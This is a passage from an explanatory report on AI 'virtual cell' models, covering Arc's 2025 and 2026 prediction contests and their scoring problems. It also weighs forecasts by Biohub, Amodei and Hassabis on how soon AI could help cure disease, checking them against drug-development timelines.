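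| Prediction for A | Distance from the real A | Distance from the real B | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 and +0.4 | 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | B (wrong) |
| Ten times larger: +4 and +4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 | A (right) |

Multiplying the prediction by ten makes it less accurate and gives it a better score.

Arc gave a zero to any entry that was worse than the baseline on a metric, however much worse it was, so teams already worse than the baseline on mean absolute error lost no further points when their error increased. The winner's error was the lowest in the top ten, but it was still more than 37 times the baseline's. LaPierre calculated that without the floor at zero, each of the top 50 would have had a negative overall score. gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that even random data, suitably transformed, sometimes outscored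 the best models.

Arc thought it unfair to change the rules halfway through, so it added a second $100,000 award, the Generalist Prize, for the best average rank on seven metrics among the 50 highest-scoring final entries. Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won it with a neural network trained on about 7 million cells. BioMap Research won the main prize. Its team had found that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical ones on two of the three metrics, so it gave its network simple statistics as inputs, such as how often each gene changed in the training data.

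Simpler methods also did well. Turbine reports in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that it came 15th. LaPierre's regression came 38th and beat State and every deep learning method that LaPierre tried. It relied on one idea, that knockdowns with similar effects in other cells will probably have similar effects in stem cells. LaPierre suspects that the deep models had mostly learned the same thing much less efficiently. Arc conceded that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics, though it saw real gains on the two metrics that teams had tried to improve.

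### The 2026 Challenge

The second contest was zero-shot. Arc ran Perturb-seq on six cell lines from different tissues, using three for the leaderboard and holding three back for the final. Competitors received only data from untreated cells of each line and a list of genes, but could train on any data.

Arc also replaced the scoring. The new discrimination score compares the pattern of a prediction and ignores its size, so multiplying every predicted change by ten no longer raises the score. The other five metrics measure the size of the error, whether the predicted changes go in the right direction, how far down the list of genes the directions stay right, which genes respond, and by how much. Arc's *cell_eval2* software scales each metric so that 0 is the average response and 1 is a repeat of the real experiment. A model that scored 1 would pass Arc's test, at least for these cells and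 metrics.

The best score in Arc's virtual cell competition was 0.4399, a little under halfway up the scale. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reported that 805 teams finished and that second to seventh place were within 0.02 of one another.

| Team | Score | Main perturbation data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers | 0.4399 | Its own Billion Cell Atlas, from over 200 disease-related cell lines | Statistical weighting of earlier experiments |
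| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies and 86 cell contexts | Separate modules for the direction of a change, its size and its spread among cells |
| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | Private and outside screens, over 37 million cells | A foundation model, corrected with measured knockdowns |

The top five all started from experimental data on what a knockdown had done in other cells, then adjusted the result to suit the untreated state of the new ones. They could do this because, of the 300 genes in the test, 277 were in public data for K562 and 298 in data for two other common cell lines. The difficulty was working out how the effect would differ in an unfamiliar cell.

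Illumina (2026) credited its atlas for the win. That is plausible, because an atlas of so many cell lines is more likely to include one that resembles the new cell. But Illumina sells sequencing, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation. The contest results can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method, because no other team ran Illumina's method on public data or its own method on Illumina's atlas.

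Teams also did well with public data. FlowState, which had no laboratory or foundation model, put much of its effort into making results from different laboratories comparable. The Korean company AgingLab came sixth using public experiments in 32 cell contexts. Xaira had a foundation model, X-Cell, but combined the model's predictions with measured knockdowns and corrected them statistically before submitting. The contest provides no evidence that a foundation model alone would have done better, but it does not rule out a larger role for one, as CellGemma's results suggest.

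### What the models get wrong

Arc's analysis of the contest, as reported by DeepTech深科技, found that the models predict responses that are too similar across different cells. In the real experiments, the effects of the same knockdown in two cell lines had an average similarity of 0.55, where 1 means identical. In the top ten models' predictions, the similarity was 0.77 to 0.89.

This is a serious weakness for a zero-shot model, whose purpose is to predict those differences. A cancer drug, for example, should harm the tumour and spare healthy tissue, and a model that predicts the same response in both cannot help much in choosing one. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said at the award ceremony that the models do not yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line. The contest's scale can hide this weakness because its zero point is the average response. A team could score well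 above zero by copying each knockdown's effect from another kind of cell, without predicting anything specific to the new one.

The models also predicted changes in far too many genes. A typical knockdown in the leaderboard data significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 and Xaira's 122 to 136. Even if Illumina's list had included all 44, more than nine in ten of its genes would have been false positives. A biologist could follow up just the strongest predictions, but that would work only if the model ranked them reliably.

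Part of the excess may come from how the teams produced individual cells. Most of them first predicted an average change and then generated a population of cells around it. If the generated cells vary too little, a statistical test will find significant changes where there are none. The average also doesn't show whether every cell changed slightly or a few changed a lot. The method of generating cells affected the ranking too. With the average changes held fixed, switching methods could move a score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

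These problems were worst in U-87MG, a brain tumour line, where a typical knockdown changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines in the final. The models' scores fell markedly there. Rankings near the top also shifted between the leaderboard and the final, so a model tuned on one set of cells may not keep its lead on another.

### From scores to laboratory use

A high score means a model predicts RNA well in cell lines grown in a dish. Turbine calls RNA only a "fingerprint" of the cell's hidden state and would rather test models on the decisions researchers have to make. LaPierre makes a similar point by comparing these contests with CASP, where a better score meant a more useful tool because a protein's structure was useful to know. It is much less clear what a biologist gains from a model that is slightly better at telling knockdowns apart. LaPierre would also like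 contests to test whether models predict the state a cell ends up in, since cells can reach the same state through different genes.

The contest results support a modest use for the models. When a laboratory cannot perturb the cells of interest, a model can combine hundreds of experiments on other cells into a better first guess than the average response. The laboratory can then test the most promising genes in whatever way is available. When the experiment is cheap and easy, a model whose accuracy is less than halfway between that of the average response and that of a real repeat of the experiment is a poor replacement for it.

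Direct evidence that a model is useful has to come from testing its predictions. Wang and colleagues used CellGemma to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, so that CAR T cells, immune cells engineered to target that protein, could recognise them. They used the model to screen 15,000 compounds and the effects of reducing the activity of genes across the genome, then tested some of the candidates it identified that were absent from the training data. Several compounds raised the amount of GPNMB on the cells and helped the CAR T cells kill them, though the effects varied between cell lines.

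This is better evidence than a leaderboard position because the model identified compounds that worked in real cells. But it concerns one protein in one type of cancer, and a few successes do not show that the model's predictions for the other compounds were accurate or that its selections were better than an expert's.

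## How long from a cell model to cures

Even if a virtual cell predicted every experiment correctly, a company would still have to design a drug, test it in animals and people, and persuade regulators to approve it before it could cure patients. Forecasts about AI and medicine therefore give dates for three different events: a model predicts cells well, a treatment reaches patients, or medicine has dealt with most diseases.

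### What Biohub and Arc expect

Biohub's nearest target dates are for the cell model. According to 朱, it hopes to have its first large new datasets in about a year and strongly predictive models within five years, or by about 2031. Rives was less definite in April 2026, telling Axios that he saw "a path to building accurate predictive models of the cell". Prater (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg and Dr. Priscilla Chan's plan to prevent, cure, and manage*, reported an earlier ten-year goal to better understand how human cells work by 2033.

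CASP, the protein contest on which Arc modelled its own, began in 1994. It took 26 years to produce a winner that changed biology, AlphaFold 2, which reached roughly experimental accuracy on most of the contest's proteins in 2020. If virtual cells took as long from Arc's first contest in 2025, they would reach a similar point in about 2051. This date is a simple extrapolation, and Arc has not forecast it.

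The wait could be shorter or longer. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of 253,000 structures collected over five decades. "We do not yet have the equivalent of the PDB for cells," Biohub's Tom Sercu says in GEN's *Virtual Cells Go Multiscale to Predict Complex Biology*. Laboratories can now collect cell data much faster than they once solved protein structures; Tahoe-100M, for example, contains data on 100 million cells. But a cell's response depends on its type, condition and neighbours, whereas a protein usually has one main shape to predict.

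The founders have also become more optimistic about how soon all diseases could be cured, prevented or managed. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and Chan wrote, "With advances in AI, we now believe this may be possible much sooner." In June 2026, Zuckerberg said on the No Priors podcast episode *Biohub: The Future of Biology is Open-Source* (2026) that the end of the century had once seemed "a stretch" to him, but "Now, I think it's too conservative." He didn't give a new target year, and he added that solving today's diseases would expose others.

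Chan was more cautious on the same podcast. She expected science to speed up but was less sure "exactly how we translate to the clinic", and thought clinical research would have to change. Rives didn't give a date for cures either when Biohub announced its new partners in October, but said an accurate model could "open up completely new paths for cures".

### The decade-scale claims

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the most detailed argument for a much faster schedule in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he compares to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

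Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" rather than a cell simulator. It would choose experiments, run them through robots or human staff, and invent new methods. It might build or use a virtual cell, but his argument doesn't depend on one.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate, for three reasons. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year,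 because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei acknowledges that the factor of ten is a guess, and CRISPR is a less clear example than it looks. Biologists worked out what it does in bacteria partly by matching its sequences to those of viruses, and in 1990 they had few such sequences to compare, so even a cleverer scientist might have been stuck. However, Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude has discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. This is the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind, though his forecast requires about ten a year.

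Amodei sets a high standard of success, which Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* summarizes as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. A passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering adds a doubling of life expectancy to 150. This standard doesn't cover "all diseases", but managing the ones it does cover would not be enough to meet it. Amodei hopes that today's children will grow up to think of disease as people now think of scurvy or smallpox.

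Amodei has since repeated the forecast with much the same end date. The essay gave 7 to 12 years on an aggressive AI timeline, or 2031 to 2036. In September 2026 he said five to ten years for most diseases, according to Mion. In November he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Ramesh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had written that powerful AI might be one or two years away or considerably further off. If it arrives in 2028, the 5 to 10 years he allows after its arrival will end between 2033 and 2038. His forecast to investors ends before late 2036, so it leaves out the last years of that range.

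Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, has made a broader claim with less argument behind it. When the CBS programme 60 Minutes asked him whether AI could end all disease, he answered, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans*, 2025). He reasoned that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or weeks. But the whole process, including trials, takes roughly ten years, and faster design shortens only the beginning.

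Hassabis was vaguer in 2026, when he spoke at Google's developer conference of "one day solving all disease", according to Feedbagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"* (2026). In the description of a June interview, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), the interviewer, not Hassabis, promises cures for every disease within a decade. The 15-year timeline in Fortune (2026) is for the benefits of AI in general.

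| Claim | Date it implies | What would be true by then |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub's hope for its models (2026) | About 2031 | A model predicts cells well |
| CASP's pace, counted from Arc's first contest | About 2051 | A model predicts cells well |
| Hassabis on 60 Minutes (2025) | About 2035 | AI has ended all disease |
| Amodei to investors (2026) | Before late 2036 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness are gone |
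| Chan and Zuckerberg's original goal (2016) | 2100 | Scientists can cure, prevent or manage all diseases |
| Zuckerberg on No Priors (2026) | Before 2100, no year given | The same |

None of these is a date for the first treatment from a virtual cell. That date depends on every step between the model and the patient.

### From prediction to cure

The argument that virtual cells will lead to cures has six premises:

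1. A model accurately predicts how cells respond to a change.
2. Predictions learned from cells in a dish also hold in tissues and patients.
3. Researchers can then choose better targets, the molecules that drugs act on.
4. Fewer drugs fail in trials as a result.
5. Trials and approval take less time.
6. The treatments reach the people who need them.

Current models fall well short of the first premise. Even the winner of Arc's 2026 contest scored less than halfway between simply predicting the average response and repeating the experiment. Rives told Axios that predictions become exponentially more useful as the data grow, though the rate is unknown. Meanwhile, a model can help laboratories choose experiments.

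Moving from the dish to the patient is harder. A dish has no blood supply, no hormones and usually no immune system. A model of immune cells alone, or of pancreatic cells alone, would miss how the two interact in type 1 diabetes. On No Priors, Zuckerberg proposed modeling proteins first, then cells, then whole systems such as the immune system. Biohub researchers also study transparent zebrafish, in which they can watch cells develop inside a living animal.

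Cell atlases might help sooner with side effects. If an atlas shows that kidney cells carry the receptor a drug acts on, researchers can look for kidney damage before the first patient takes the drug. This use is fairly convincing because it relies on measurements of human tissue rather than a complete simulation. But an atlas doesn't show how much of the drug will reach the kidney, or what the liver will turn it into first.

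Better drug targets probably matter, because drugs whose targets have support from human genetics succeed more often. But Chan pointed out that for some diseases, scientists understand the path from gene to illness and still can't intervene. Biohub's protein models may be more useful for those diseases than a virtual cell. In one test, Biohub scientists made 96 proteins that a model had designed and found that some bound their targets tightly.

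Getting a treatment to the right cells is another obstacle. The Biohub team mentioned KJ Muldoon, a baby in Philadelphia whose doctors used a CRISPR treatment made for him alone to correct a mutation in his liver. They could do this partly because the liver is easy to reach. Treatments are harder to deliver to the brain and to many tumours.

### Failed trials

*The Virtual Cell Revolution* (Karim and Maini, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and that each new drug costs more than $2 billion to bring to market. If every candidate had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a company would need to test 22 for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, because the chance of all 22 failing is 0.9²², or just under 10 per cent. Doubling the success rate to 20 per cent would cut the number to 11. Testing fewer candidates would save a great deal of money,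 but each trial would take as long as before.

Real drug candidates aren't independent, because several drugs for one disease often rest on the same theory of its cause. If that theory is wrong, they all fail. Adding more candidates based on it achieves little, but using a model to detect the error early could save many years.

So far there is little clinical evidence that AI improves the odds. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published an encouraging result for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company had used AI to find the target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by about 20 on a placebo. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug slows the disease over years.

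The companies behind the boldest forecasts are at an earlier stage. Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion in November and reported positive preclinical results, meaning those obtained before any tests in people. It has not yet started its first human trial, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026). Anthropic also has drug programmes, some for rare childhood diseases, and Ramesh reports that most of this work is preclinical too.

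Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, called the idea that AI could cure 90 per cent of diseases within seven years "complete BS". Vertex assessed about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and none independently produced a working drug. This is good evidence against companies' claims that their software can already find drugs unaided, but weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which is about AI that does not exist yet.

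### Faster approval, and access

Amodei argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work, and researchers need a huge number of patients to detect a small benefit. That number falls with the square of the effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many patients. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious, as with the Covid vaccines, which they approved in nine months. Amodei thinks about a year per drug is realistic.

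This is right about the number of patients but not always about the time. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait until enough untreated people develop it, however well the drug works. The Covid trials were quick partly because so many volunteers caught the virus within months.

Researchers could wait less if an early sign, such as a blood test result, reliably predicted who would fall ill. Amodei also suggests that AI may produce better laboratory models, or even simulations, of what will happen in people. A virtual cell could contribute to these. But regulators would want proof that any such substitute predicts real outcomes, and for a slow disease that proof would take years.

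Amodei argues that medicines generally reach patients once they exist. Measles is a counterexample, because it still kills children despite its vaccine. This is a bigger problem for his forecast than for CZI's goal of helping scientists, because his forecast requires that almost nobody still has these diseases.

### A drug from a 2031 model

Suppose Biohub has its strongly predictive model at the start of 2031, and the model immediately points to a way to stop the immune attack in type 1 diabetes. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, estimates that developing a drug takes 10 to 12 years. The host of No Priors put the total as high as 15, with only "a few years" for designing the molecule and testing it before human trials. If development takes 12 years, including three before human trials, the first patient would receive the drug in 2034 and regulators would approve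 it in 2043.

Optimists expect development to get faster. The chief executive of Novartis thinks AI will cut it from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*. The table below represents Amodei's view as one year in the laboratory and three one-year trials, because he expects a drug to need "a few tries".

| Time from target to approval | First approval |
|---|---|
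| 15 years (No Priors host) | 2046 |
| 12 years (top of the usual range) | 2043 |
| 10 years (bottom of the usual range) | 2041 |
| 8 years (Novartis) | 2039 |
| 4 years (based on Amodei) | 2035 |

All the dates except those in the last row assume that the first drug works, but nine in ten drugs fail. If the developer gave up after six years and started again with a new target, the 12-year schedule would end in 2049. Three years may also be too short for the early work. Six years after AlphaFold 2's success, Isomorphic, which grew out of AlphaFold, has yet to test a drug in people. It spent some of that time building further models, so other developers might be quicker.

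For regulators to approve a drug at the end of 2036, its development must start by the end of 2024 if it takes 12 years, or by the end of 2028 if it takes 8. Both dates come before Biohub expects its model. New drugs from a virtual cell can therefore help fulfil Amodei's decade-scale forecast only if the model arrives early or if trials become about as short as he expects. New uses for existing drugs are a partial exception, because those drugs have already passed safety tests.

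Even in the fastest case, a single drug for a single disease would arrive in 2035. Ending most disease by 2036 would take hundreds of such successes at nearly the same time. Pfizer's Chris Boshoff does not expect such sudden progress. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article contrasts Amodei's promise with Boshoff's description of AI spreading quietly through drug development.

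The 2100 goal allows far more time. Five 12-year rounds of drug development would fit one after another between 2031 and 2100, and researchers could learn from the failures of each round before starting the next. Four rounds would still fit if good cell models took until 2051.

The 2100 goal is difficult because it covers all diseases, including roughly 7,000 rare ones. If 6,000 of those still lacked a treatment in 2043, meeting the goal would take about 105 new treatments a year. The US regulator now approves around 50 new drugs a year for all diseases. Developing a separate drug for each disease, as companies do now, would be too slow. Gene editing might be fast enough for inherited diseases, because developers could reuse most of a treatment like KJ's and change only the part that finds the mutation, provided regulators did not make them test every version from the beginning.
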